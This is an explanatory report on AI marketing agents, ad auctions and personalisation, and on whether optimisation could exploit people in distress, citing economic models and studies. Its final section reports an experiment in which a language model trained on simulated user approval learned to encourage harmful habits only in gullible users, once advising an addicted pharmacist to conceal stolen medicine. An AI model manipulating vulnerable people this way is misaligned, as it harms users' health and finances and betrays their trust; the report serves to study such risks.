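# AI marketing agents, personalised manipulation and mental health

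## What AI marketing agents do, and what the worry is

An AI marketing agent is software that pursues a marketing goal over many steps and chooses for itself whom to address, what to say and when, how much to bid for advertising space, and how to reply when the person writes back. Older marketing software carries out a plan that somebody wrote beforehand, such as sending the spring newsletter to everyone who bought last year. An agent starts from a goal, such as gaining as many new subscribers as possible at under $30 each, and works out a plan by trial and error.

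By the end of 2026, large advertising platforms and smaller software companies both offered some version of this, usually with people still controlling part of the process. The worry is that a system rewarded for sales or attention will detect when a person is anxious, lonely, manic or addicted, and exploit that state because it makes them easier to sell to. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it or even knowing about it. How realistic the danger is depends a good deal on how these systems work, and most of the technology behind them is older than the language models they now use.

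### How a personalised advertisement reaches a person

Personalisation means using data about a person to choose or write the message they receive. For example, an online shop that sells running shoes might choose a message for a woman because she is reading about half-marathon training on her phone.

The process begins with data. The platform she is using has a record of what she has looked at, clicked on and searched for, roughly where she is, and what device she has. The shop can add its list of past customers and put a small piece of code, called a pixel, on its website. The pixel sends data to the platform when she visits or buys something.

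A statistical model uses these data to estimate how likely she is to respond to each advertisement that could fill the next slot on her screen. Advertisers care most about conversions, which are the actions they pay to bring about, such as a purchase, a deposit or a subscription. The value of showing her an advertisement depends on the estimated chance of a conversion. If selling a pair of shoes is worth $40 to the shop, showing an advertisement for them to someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of buying is worth 4 cents, and showing the same advertisement to someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance is worth 40 cents.

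An auction then decides which advertisement she sees. It takes a fraction of a second and happens again for every slot. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for businesses that want to advertise in the chatbot, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The guide doesn't give the formula, but in the textbook version each advertiser makes a bid, b, and the platform gives each advertisement a relevance score, r. The advertisement with the highest b × r wins, and its advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the runner-up's b × r divided by the winner's r.

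Suppose the shoe shop bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.03, and a bank bids $5 with a relevance of 0.02. The products are 0.12 and 0.10, so the shop wins despite its lower bid, and pays 0.10 ÷ 0.03, or about $3.33. With a relevance of 0.05, it would have paid $2. Advertisers therefore pay less per click to reach people who the model predicts are likely to respond. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long said that its own auction works similarly, multiplying the bid by the estimated probability of the desired action and adding a term for the advertisement's quality.

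The advertiser's choice of audience therefore only partly determines who sees an advertisement. The shop may ask for all adults in Ohio, but it can't afford to reach all of them, so the platform spends the money on those with the highest predicted response. This automatic choice of which eligible users see an advertisement is called delivery optimisation. The platform's model makes the choice using patterns that the shop never sees.

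When the woman buys, the pixel reports the sale, or the shop's server reports it through a direct data connection (a "conversions API"). The platform can then record a success and link it to everything it knew about her when it showed the advertisement. The system may aim for something other than what the advertiser pays for. OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT's conversion-optimised campaigns with click billing, advertisers pay for valid clicks, while the system tries to reach people likely to go on and buy.

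Finally, the results feed the next round of predictions. In its launch statement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it would use early ad performance and feedback to improve relevance. Every platform of this kind does something similar, and the loop has no natural end point. It records clicks and sales, but not whether the buyer could afford the shoes or was glad of them a week later, unless somebody builds a way to measure that.

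### What agents add

Before generative AI, people wrote the advertisements. A marketer produced five or ten, and the platform worked out who should see which. Generative AI removes that limit on supply. The most extreme form of this is usually called hyper-personalisation, in which a system generates content for one person and adjusts it as that person responds. Most current tools stop well short of it. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio in which marketers make several versions of one video by changing the sound, length, captions or closing scene. Those versions are for groups of people. Advertising text that changes with the user's conversation comes closer to hyper-personalisation. 최 (2026), writing in the Korean press in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, listed such a feature among OpenAI's announcements of September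 2026, along with automatic translation into the user's language.

When advertisements cost little to produce, marketers can test them in large numbers. Ten headlines, ten pictures and five closing lines combine into 500 advertisements, more than a marketer would write by hand. The system shows each one to some people, moves the budget towards the advertisements that earn more conversions, and keeps a small share for testing the rest. Platforms encourage this. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) advises businesses to "build for coverage, not just one message" and to give each variation a different angle, so that the system has more chances to find a match.

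Enthusiasts and critics both tend to overlook a statistical limit on such testing. If one viewer in a hundred buys, a variant shown to a thousand people brings in about ten sales, give or take three by luck. A rival variant with thirteen sales may be no better. With 500 variants and an ordinary budget, most of the differences are noise. One person who sees a shop's advertisements perhaps twenty times and buys once also provides almost no information about herself, so the system relies on data from other people who left similar traces. Large platforms and advertisers, with millions of conversions to pool, can therefore find fine-grained patterns that a small shop's own agent can't.

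Agents also work from goals rather than instructions. Meta's *Overview* of its Marketing API, which lets outside software run an advertising account, describes a campaign as having a single objective and containing groups of advertisements. Each group has a budget, a schedule, an audience and a bid, and each advertisement has its own text and pictures. A person used to make all these decisions. Software can now create, change, pause or delete any part of a campaign in response to performance data, and if a language model runs that software, the person only has to supply the objective and the money.

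Braze, a customer-messaging company, sells a fairly pure example of the goal-driven approach. The tool came out of its 2025 purchase of a start-up, OfferFit, and uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a higher numerical reward. The marketer chooses the number to maximise, such as revenue per customer, and lists the discounts, subject lines, channels (email or text message) and sending times the system can use. For each customer, the system picks a combination, sends the message and uses the response to adjust its next choice. If offering a larger discount on Sunday nights works for some group of customers, the system learns to do so without anyone writing that rule, and the marketer may discover the pattern only afterwards, or never look for it.

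The last addition is live conversation. People can ignore a banner ad, and it records only clicks. A sales chatbot can ask what a person needs and answer their objections within a few minutes, using the person's own words. People tell chatbots a lot, including why they want something and what is holding them back. Good salespeople have always had this kind of information, but never about millions of people at once or with a complete record of what worked.

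### ChatGPT's advertisements

The clearest case of these parts coming together is OpenAI, which built an advertising business in under a year. The pilot started on 9 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*, for logged-in adults in the United States on the free tier and the low-cost Go plan. Early advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000. In May the company opened a self-service tool and let businesses pay per click instead of per view. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, paying per click lets businesses tie spending more closely to what people do after seeing an ad.

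Advertising on ChatGPT grew quickly. On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, that advertising now reached 89 countries, and that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. The advertiser figure is a running total since launch, so it includes businesses that tried one small campaign and left. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 20,000 advertisers for late August, and put the number of countries at 83 rather than 89.

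The advertisement appears below the chatbot's answer. To choose it, the system looks at the current conversation, the advertisement and the page it links to, and the advertiser's hints about the kinds of conversation the product might suit. If the user has left ad personalisation on, the system also uses what OpenAI calls "select signals" from the person's wider use of ChatGPT. If personalisation is off, the system ignores other chats and the user's advertisement history, but OpenAI tells users in its help pages that the current chat still counts. The company did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

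EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives a more detailed account of the steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and uses them to find advertisements that might fit.
2. A language model, given extra training for this job, interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
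3. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, along with targeting and policy rules, budgets and duplicates.
4. An auction sets the placement and the price.
5. A final check can still suppress an advertisement as inappropriate, and another language model writes a neutral introduction for the one that appears.

Search advertising matched ads to the words a person typed. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported a new element, a language model that interprets intention across several turns of a conversation. David Dugan, who leads OpenAI's advertising sales, gave an innocent example in AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now*. He said that around 20% of questions to ChatGPT show direct commercial intent. Someone who asks about a good time of year for a family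 trip to the Alps has not shown any yet, but the question "could be predictive of possibilities". A system that can infer a future ski purchase from that question is making an inference about the person, and the same ability could in principle extend to less innocent matters, though evidence is needed to show whether it does. OpenAI's policy is to keep advertisements away from sensitive conversations.

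The system's aim has also shifted towards clicks and other outcomes. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August most campaigns paid per click or optimised for an outcome, and annualised revenue had reached $1 billion. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives the company's revenue goals as $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. A fortyfold increase in about four years would put considerable pressure on whoever decides how hard the system should sell.

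ChatGPT's advertising system selects and prices advertisements and steers their delivery towards outcomes, but it does not plan, so it is not yet an agent in the full sense. The closest format is Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI announced on 16 September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Users who click on certain advertisements can tell a business-sponsored chatbot what matters to them, ask it questions and follow a link to the business's website when ready. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's assurance that this conversation is labelled and kept separate from both ChatGPT's independent answers and the original chat. Only selected advertisers in the United States had access at that point.

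Some weeks earlier, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) had described how the agent is set up, relaying what the analyst Juozas Kaziukenas found in the advertisers' tool. OpenAI's software reads the business's website and builds a profile from it. The business then adds its own instructions, a product list, connections to live data and forms for collecting customers' contact details. The instructions deserve the most attention, because a business could write "answer questions accurately" or "do not let the customer leave without a booking". MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described the agent's tasks as answering questions, recommending products and capturing leads, the last of which is easy to count and therefore easy to optimise.

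### Meta's plan, and what has shipped

In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta planned to fully automate advertising by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, a business would submit a budget and either a product image or a web address. Meta's AI would then create the pictures, video and text, decide who should see them, and divide the campaign between Facebook and Instagram. It would also show people different versions of the same advertisement in real time, for instance based on their location. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the plan "a redefinition of the category of advertising".

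Much of this already exists as separate tools. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta began to roll out new tools for writing, making and testing advertisements in June 2026. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) says that advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. In July, Meta's new image generator was still due to be added to Advantage+, its automated advertising suite (MediaPost, *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite*, 2026). In October, Meta presented agent features for creating and optimising campaigns (Engage, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*, 2026), though *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes several of that month's additions as tests. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* describes Meta's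 conversational product, Business Agent, as a way for businesses to run personalised customer experiences.

Automated audience selection is long established, businesses already use generated text and images, and agents that manage campaigns have partly arrived. The announcements do not add up to the single step described in 2025, in which a business supplies a picture and a budget and gets back a finished campaign that adjusts itself. In a product launch, "end-to-end" means that the tools together cover the whole process, and a business may still review and approve a fair amount of work between stages.

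### Agents that trade with each other

In October 2025 a group of advertising-technology companies, including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic, published the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), which gives agents a common format for buying and selling advertising across platforms. It builds on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. An advertiser's agent can query a publisher's agent in ordinary language about available space and audiences, compare offers, place an order and collect the results. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, covers AdCP as an industry protocol in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

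AdCP contains no persuasion or learning, so it bears on the worry only indirectly. If agents can buy ad space anywhere, a pattern that one of them discovers on one website can be used on the same person on the next, and fewer people are involved who might notice something odd about it. But the publication of a standard doesn't show that much money moves through it. Ordinary connections between systems are also spreading. In November 2026 advertisers were using software from Magnite and PubMatic to set budgets and place bids for space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

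### What vendors promise

The decisions that all these systems make without a person are small and very frequent: which advertisement to show, to whom and at what price, and which variant gets more of the budget. People still mostly make the larger decisions about what to sell, how much to spend and what counts as success. An agent may propose answers to these too, and if a busy shop owner accepts every proposal, the agent is close to autonomous in practice.

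Vendors make bigger claims, but their figures are hard to interpret. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT ads* reports a claim by Smartly, an advertising-software company that works with OpenAI, that a chat format it runs on Meta's platforms drives five times more sales than Meta's basic advertisements. People who open a chat with a shopping assistant may well have been keener to buy already. Without a randomly chosen comparison group that never had the chat option, we can't tell how many of the extra sales the chat caused. OpenAI's claim that an online shop earned three times its advertising spend over 28 days has the same problem.

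Some practitioners also doubt how autonomous these agents are. Marc Langenfeld of the agency VaynerMedia told Campaign Asia that AI is not yet a "set and forget" solution and still gets product descriptions wrong. When OpenAI's Asad Awan suggested that businesses might simply ask ChatGPT to run their advertising, the marketer Anthony Higman replied sarcastically that the AI would surely never recommend settings designed to drain the customer's budget, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI exec wants advertisers to ditch agencies and just prompt ChatGPT*. An agent that a platform supplies may serve the platform's revenue, the advertiser's sales or the user's interests, and these can conflict. Andrew Frank of the research firm Gartner, speaking to Digiday, called the tension between user trust and advertising in a system that gives advice "the dual-alignment problem".

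### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

All advertising tries to influence people, and most of that influence is unobjectionable. Persuasion here means giving a person reasons or information to weigh, such as that a pair of shoes is light or costs $90 until Friday. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. The same message can do either, since "only two left" is useful information when it is true but manipulative when the warehouse is full.

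A man who has been spending too much at an online shop late at night might unsubscribe from its messages and delete his saved card. Within the hour, he might get a 40% discount that expires at midnight, because in past data, people who had just tried to stop often came back if the price dropped right then. The discount is real and gives him a reason to buy, but the offer is still clearly manipulative. Its timing works only because his resolve is weak, and he would be free to think about the same offer if it came after a night's sleep.

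A reminder to a forgetful customer is harder to classify, since poor memory is also a weakness and the reminder works because of it. If she meant to reorder her contact lenses, the message helps her do what she had already decided to do. If she put a coat in her basket, decided against it and forgot about it, a fifth reminder depends on her being tired of deciding. One rough test is whether she would still be content with the message if she knew why it came when it did. A system that only has data on opened messages and purchases can't apply this test, because the lenses and the coat may produce identical records.

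Psychological vulnerability means a lasting condition or a passing state that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests. Addiction is a lasting example. Grief, loneliness and mania (a period of abnormally high mood and energy, in which people often spend recklessly) can come and go. Passing states make timing valuable to a seller, because a person who handles advertising well for most of the year may be easier to influence during the rest of it.

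Mental-health harm means the onset or worsening of a disorder, or serious distress. It doesn't include annoyance, regret or financial loss alone, such as wasting money on a coat and never wearing it. Someone who empties a savings account during a manic episode and then becomes depressed over the debt has suffered mental-health harm, and the purchases contributed to it.

### The four steps

Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that strong commercial incentives could in time erode the company's early safeguards, and drew a parallel with the history of advertising at Facebook, according to Communicate's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. But the company also has a commercial reason to hold back, because a chatbot that people stop trusting loses its users and, with them, its advertising revenue. Both incentives are real, and arguing about which is stronger doesn't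 settle how the systems affect people. That requires examining the four steps on which the worry rests.

- **Detection of vulnerability.** The system's data must differ, in a way it can pick up, between people who are in a vulnerable state and people who are not. No label such as "anxious" has to exist anywhere in the software. A score that rises when people are anxious is enough. The step fails if the traces are too faint, or if they reveal no more than an ordinary interest in the product.
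- **Learning to use it.** The system must come to treat vulnerable people differently because doing so pays. It might not pay. People in distress may have little money, or return what they buy, and a rule or a filter may close off the profitable path.
- **Change in behaviour.** The tailored message must lead people to do something they would otherwise not have done. A platform that shows advertisements to people who were about to buy anyway will report excellent results and will have changed very little.
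- **Damage to mental health.** The changed behaviour must bring about a disorder, make one worse or cause serious distress. A great deal of successful selling does nothing of the kind.

The worry is justified only if all four steps hold, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A model that can recognise depression from someone's messages may never have been given a goal that this ability would serve. An experiment showing that a chatbot changes what people buy may have involved healthy volunteers choosing between two brands of headphones.

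When a step is missing, weaker and separate complaints remain. If a system detects loneliness, exploits it and sells more, but the buyers suffer no lasting harm, they have still been treated unfairly and may have a legal claim. If gambling advertisements make addicted people worse without any detection or learning, the problem is the product and the volume of its advertising, and an AI agent adds nothing except perhaps more advertising.

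## Theory: why a system told only to sell could exploit distress

In theory, a system told only to sell as much as possible could learn to detect customers' vulnerability and use it, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. This could happen if a few things are true of the customers and the data they leave behind.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The system's reward counts conversions, and every conversion counts the same whoever the buyer is.
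2. Some people in distress are more likely to convert when a message puts pressure on them, while most other people are less likely to.
3. The system's data about those people differ, at least slightly, from its data about everyone else.
4. The system can send different messages to different people, and it tries enough of them to find out what works on whom.

If all four hold, the policy (the rule that picks an action for each situation) with the highest reward puts pressure on people in distress and no one else. If p(m, x) is the chance that a person with data x converts after message m, a system that must send everyone the same message does best with the one that has the highest average p. A system that can choose separately for each x can pick the message with the highest p each time. Its expected conversions are therefore at least as high, and strictly higher whenever different messages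 work best on different people. The formula has no term for distress, which matters only if it changes which message works best.

This conclusion applies to the best possible policy, which a real system may never find. However, some language models trained on simulated users have learned to single out the vulnerable ones, as a later section describes. Whether distressed people respond more to pressure is also an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a casino and a shoe shop.

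### An example with compulsive buyers

Suppose an online shop has two messages. The neutral one converts 2% of everyone who gets it. The urgent one has a countdown clock and a warning about low stock. It puts most people off and converts only 1% of them, but 3% of the shop's audience are buying compulsively, and it converts 10% of those. The figures are invented. For an audience of 100,000, they give these sales:

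| Policy | Sales to 3,000 compulsive buyers | Sales to 97,000 others | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral message to all | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 2.00% |
| Urgent message to all | 300 | 970 | 1,270 | 1.27% |
| Urgent to compulsive buyers, neutral to others | 300 | 1,940 | 2,240 | 2.24% |

A marketer who shows each message to a random half of the audience and compares the averages will see 1.27% for the urgent message and 2% for the other, and will drop the urgent one. Compulsive buyers would have to make up more than a ninth of the audience for the urgent message to win. Comparing averages therefore unintentionally protects them from it.

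A personalising system compares the messages within each group. Among compulsive buyers, the difference between 10% and 2% is so large that about 140 people per message would normally be enough to detect it. Sales then rise by 12%. The whole increase comes from 3% of the audience, who now buy five times as much as before, but the shop owner sees only the overall increase.

The system doesn't need to recognise compulsive buyers accurately, because the urgent message sells more in any group where more than one person in nine is buying compulsively. Suppose that late-night browsing and a run of recent orders pick out 60% of the compulsive buyers, but also 10% of everyone else. Of the 11,500 people selected, 1,800, or about 16%, are compulsive buyers. Sending this group the urgent message still increases sales, but only slightly. The overall rate rises to 2.05%, and the system would need roughly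 20,000 such people per message to distinguish the gain from chance. Weaker signals therefore make the gain smaller and harder to detect. The prediction studies discussed later address how weak the real signals are.

The result also depends on what the system is rewarded for. If each sale brings a $20 profit, the urgent message earns an extra $160 from every hundred compulsive buyers. If the system counts only purchases that people keep, and nobody returns anything bought after the neutral message, compulsive buyers would have to return more than 80% of what they bought after the urgent message before the neutral message earned more. If each return also costs the shop $20 in postage and handling, the threshold falls to 40%.

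If the shop subtracted more than $20 from the reward for each extra sale to account for harm, the system would stop sending the urgent message. Subtracting $19 would change nothing, because each extra sale would still bring a small gain. Somebody would therefore have to measure the harm and set the penalty high enough to reflect it. *Choice Hygiene for "Consumer Neuroscientists"?* (Christensen, Farahi and colleagues, 2022) criticises brain researchers who work in marketing for assuming that people need whatever they crave. Counting every sale as a success amounts to the same assumption.

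Averages can mislead researchers as well as marketers. The Centre for Future Generations, in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, argues that studies relating overall social media use to mental health will find small average effects even if some users suffer serious harm. The arithmetic of the example supports this. But researchers would also find a small average effect if serious harm were very rare, so the finding can't settle whether it is.

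### Finding a weakness without understanding it

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit the limits of their customers' reasoning, for example by charging $9.99, which people read as closer to $9 than $10. They thought competition would spread the practice, since companies that held back would lose business to those that didn't. Ryan Calo updated the idea in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014). He accepted that the older tricks had done only limited damage, such as a slightly higher price or an impulse purchase. A retailer that can change its website only for everybody at once loses some customers with every change, and a marketer who tests by averages is in the same position.

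Calo expected online commerce to remove this limit. Companies now keep detailed records of what customers do and control the whole setting in which customers choose. They can also approach customers at any moment, instead of waiting for them to walk into a shop.

Calo's main contribution is to explain how a company could discover weaknesses that no psychologist has described. Psychologists start with a hypothesis about how people go wrong and test it in an experiment, whereas a company can work backwards from millions of transactions. It looks for occasions when customers departed from their usual behaviour in ways that made the company money, records the circumstances, and targets customers when those circumstances recur. Calo first considered comparing customers with a model of rational choice, but conceded that this was probably infeasible, because what is rational for one person may not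 be for another. Comparing them with typical behaviour, or with their own past, avoids the problem. If people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the company can use the pattern without knowing why it exists.

He also described "means-based targeting", in which the product stays the same but the sales pitch changes. People who tend to follow others see a toothpaste described as a best-seller, and people who worry about missing out see "while supplies last". The shop's neutral and urgent messages are a simple example.

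Calo gave the example of someone who is vulnerable only briefly, after a long day at work. He relied partly on research suggesting that willpower runs down with use, a finding that psychologists have since struggled to reproduce. His argument doesn't need this finding, because a search through sales data will pick up whatever predicts purchases.

Calo admitted to some speculation. He pointed to signs that companies would do this, including a patent application for advertising based on behavioural economics and the existing trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable people. Vladeck (2014), in *Digital Marketing, Consumer Protection, and the First Amendment*, agreed with him about the power of digital marketing but thought some factors might reduce the risks.

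*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a market where AI agents shop for consumers, and the platform and its sellers each use reinforcement learning. The shopping agents are biased towards early items, and the platform learns to place high-bidding sellers early. The sellers learn to adjust their listings, and neither they nor the platform needs to understand the bias. The biases are in software rather than in anxious or lonely people, so the paper supports only the claim that optimisation can find a weakness without anyone looking for it.

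The best-known example involving mental illness comes from *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, a talk that Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, gave at a TED conference. Someone selling plane tickets to Las Vegas used to guess at a likely audience, such as men between 25 and 35 or retired couples. A machine-learning system instead finds people who resemble past buyers. Tufekci asked what would happen if it were easier to sell the tickets to people with bipolar disorder who were about to become manic, when many people gamble. The system could detect this pattern without its operators knowing. In her view, the problem is the structure of the business rather than the intentions of the people who run it.

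The advertisement in this example doesn't need to be tailored to each person, because delivery optimisation selects who sees it. But a person entering mania might have booked the trip anyway, so the example makes targeting plausible without showing that it changes anyone's behaviour.

Tufekci added that a computer scientist told her they had predicted the onset of mania from social media posts before clinical symptoms appeared, but were too troubled to publish the work. This is weak evidence because the result is unpublished and secondhand, and better evidence exists.

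Goals other than selling could also lead a system to exploit distress. Öznur Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, applies the same logic to companion chatbots, which bring in more revenue the longer people use them. Grieving or isolated people may form stronger attachments to a chatbot, which could make emotional vulnerability a profitable category that nobody has defined.

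### When more data helps buyers, and when it hurts them

Buyers eventually find out what they have bought, which might protect them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when it does.

In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is good or bad, and she doesn't know which. She gets bad news only about bad products. It arrives at a rate γ and is conclusive, but "gloss" can hide it for a while. Gloss is whatever makes a product temporarily seem better than it is. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games that let players succeed early and then sell them extras. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average, which is about a month if ρ is 12 a year and two years if ρ is 0.5 a year.

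Before AI, neither side knows which products are glossy. The platform offers the product that the user thinks is most likely to be good, charges what she expects it to be worth, and switches to the next one if bad news about it arrives. With AI, the platform learns from data about similar users which products are glossy at the start, though it still has no direct information about which are good. The user doesn't realise that the platform knows this, so she infers nothing about a product from the platform's choice to offer it.

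To illustrate the platform's gain with invented numbers, suppose a product is worth $100 to a buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. She thinks it has a 50% chance of being good, so she will pay $50. She also knows that half of all bad products are glossy.

Only bad products can be glossy in the model, so a glossy one is worthless and she loses $50 by buying it. If the product isn't glossy, the chance that it is good rises to two thirds, so it is worth about $67 on average and she gains about $17. A platform without the data can't tell which products are glossy. A quarter of them are, so her gains and losses cancel out on average. With the data, a platform can steer her towards either kind.

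The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. As long as no bad news arrives, she becomes more confident in the product and the platform raises the price. If gloss never wore off, the price of a worthless glossy product would climb from $50 towards $67 and never fall. A product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of turning out bad, and then she will pay nothing for it. When gloss lasts long enough, the platform therefore prefers to sell her the glossy product, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the manipulation effect. When gloss wears off quickly, she soon finds out if a product is bad, so the platform earns more by guiding her to one that is more likely to be good, which they call the helpfulness effect.

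They prove that the platform's extra knowledge makes users better off when gloss is short-lived enough and worse off when it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise in both cases. They also show that offering more products can hurt users if gloss lasts and the products look about equally promising to them, because each additional product gives the platform another chance of having a glossy one to sell. If a quarter of products are glossy, the chance of at least one glossy product is 58% among three and 94% among ten.

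These results depend heavily on the user not suspecting manipulation. If she took any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of it, the platform could not use what it knew. The harm in the model is also purely economic, and nobody in it is in distress. Extending it to mental health requires a kind of gloss that depends on the buyer's state of mind. Mania is a plausible candidate, since an expensive purchase can seem like a good idea for as long as the episode lasts, which may be weeks.

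*Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) models a case closer to that of the compulsive buyers. Its consumers are either strong-willed or weak-willed, and its firms sell either ordinary goods or "temptation goods", which only the weak-willed struggle to resist. When consumers share their data, sellers of ordinary goods find the people who want them, which benefits everyone, but sellers of temptation goods also find the weak-willed. The platform can't commit to sharing the data only with sellers of ordinary goods.

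Full data sharing gives the highest total welfare if the self-control problem is mild, but no sharing is best if it is severe. Full sharing always produces the widest gap between strong-willed and weak-willed consumers. Liu and colleagues fitted the model to figures that included online sales and advertising costs for 2021, and found several stable outcomes. Compared with the outcome with the least sharing, full sharing gave 16.6% higher total welfare but an 11.3% wider gap between the two groups. A system can therefore be good for consumers overall but bad for those with the least self-control.

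Opting out only partly protects weak-willed consumers, because firms can also learn about them from other people's data. The model may overstate even this protection, since it assumes that weak-willed consumers know their weakness and plan around it. Liu and colleagues left out people who are unaware of their weakness and so would have no reason to opt out.

### Would exploiting people pay?

A shop that pressures compulsive buyers may lose them. If a regular customer is worth another $80 in future profit, driving away two extra people in every hundred cancels the $160 gained from the urgent message. This gives a shop that depends on repeat business a good reason not to pressure compulsive buyers. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) raises the related possibility that chatbots' flattery pleases users in the short term but distorts their trust in the brand later.

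The objection that exploiting customers is bad for business is much weaker when the people being exploited are the best customers. A man with a gambling addiction may regret every deposit and still come back, because the addiction that makes gambling harmful to him also keeps him gambling. The costs may also fall on another business, as when an advertising platform that charges by the click keeps its fee after the shop has to give a refund.

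Reputation protects people only if others find out what happened. In the example, 97% of the audience get a neutral message and have nothing to complain about, and many of the other 3% may be too ashamed to complain. Arbel (2019), in *Limits of Market Discipline*, argues that several distortions make consumers' reviews and other reputational information less reliable, and urges great caution about letting such information replace law.

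Designers can also reward a system for long-term value, such as a customer's spending over a year, instead of this week's sales. This would account for refunds and lost customers, but it still measures the customer's value to the company. The platform in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues maximises profit over an unlimited future and still manipulates users when a product's gloss lasts. A longer horizon could make matters worse with addictive products, since a gambler who loses $50 a week is worth $2,600 a year to the company.

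Many distressed people have little money, and some lose interest in buying anything. An optimising system would then learn to spend its budget on other people, which would protect distressed people from advertising. The argument therefore predicts exploitation only where distress makes people more likely to buy, as it may with gambling, impulse shopping or expensive loans. Being short of money protects people less when they can borrow. In a revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues treat predatory lending as the main danger for people with poor self-control.

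The same information can also help people. Calo pointed out that companies have strong incentives to please their customers, citing a hotel chain that remembers which guest needs a hypoallergenic pillow. He wanted the law to intervene only where the interests of company and customer clearly diverge. A shop that could recognise compulsive buying could switch off the countdown clock for those customers or offer them a spending limit. But a system rewarded only for conversions will do this only if it increases sales, and the shop in the example would make 240 fewer sales per 100,000 messages if it spared compulsive buyers.

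## Training experiments with simulated users

A system may never learn to exploit distressed customers, even if doing so would be profitable. Since 2024, several research teams have tested whether training leads language models to do this, and nearly all of them have used simulated people. They do so because training takes thousands of conversations, and letting a half-trained model advise people with gambling addictions would be hard to defend. But the researchers, or the models they use, then determine how the simulated customers react.

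### Training on approval

The result that later studies build on comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, who first posted it in November of that year. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further to earn users' approval. Each round of training went as follows:

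1. The current model replies to a batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. A training step makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.
5. The updated model starts the next round.

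The model has no instruction to manipulate anyone. It tries new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, so it must produce a harmful reply by chance before a good rating can reinforce that reply.

In the therapy-talk setting, a user describes one of twelve problems, including gambling, drinking and overspending, and the model writes a single reply. Another language model wrote each user's message and a short profile with a job, a history and some character traits. At first, every user wanted permission to carry on and rated the model highly for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was giving them that permission. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

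That outcome isn't very surprising, because users who reward encouragement will tend to get it. The more informative version mixed two kinds of users. "Gameable" users had profiles implying that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The other users had profiles implying that they made their own decisions, and they didn't reward it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If the model had needed to give everyone the same kind of answer, encouragement would have lowered its average approval, for the same reason that the urgent message fails when a marketer compares averages.

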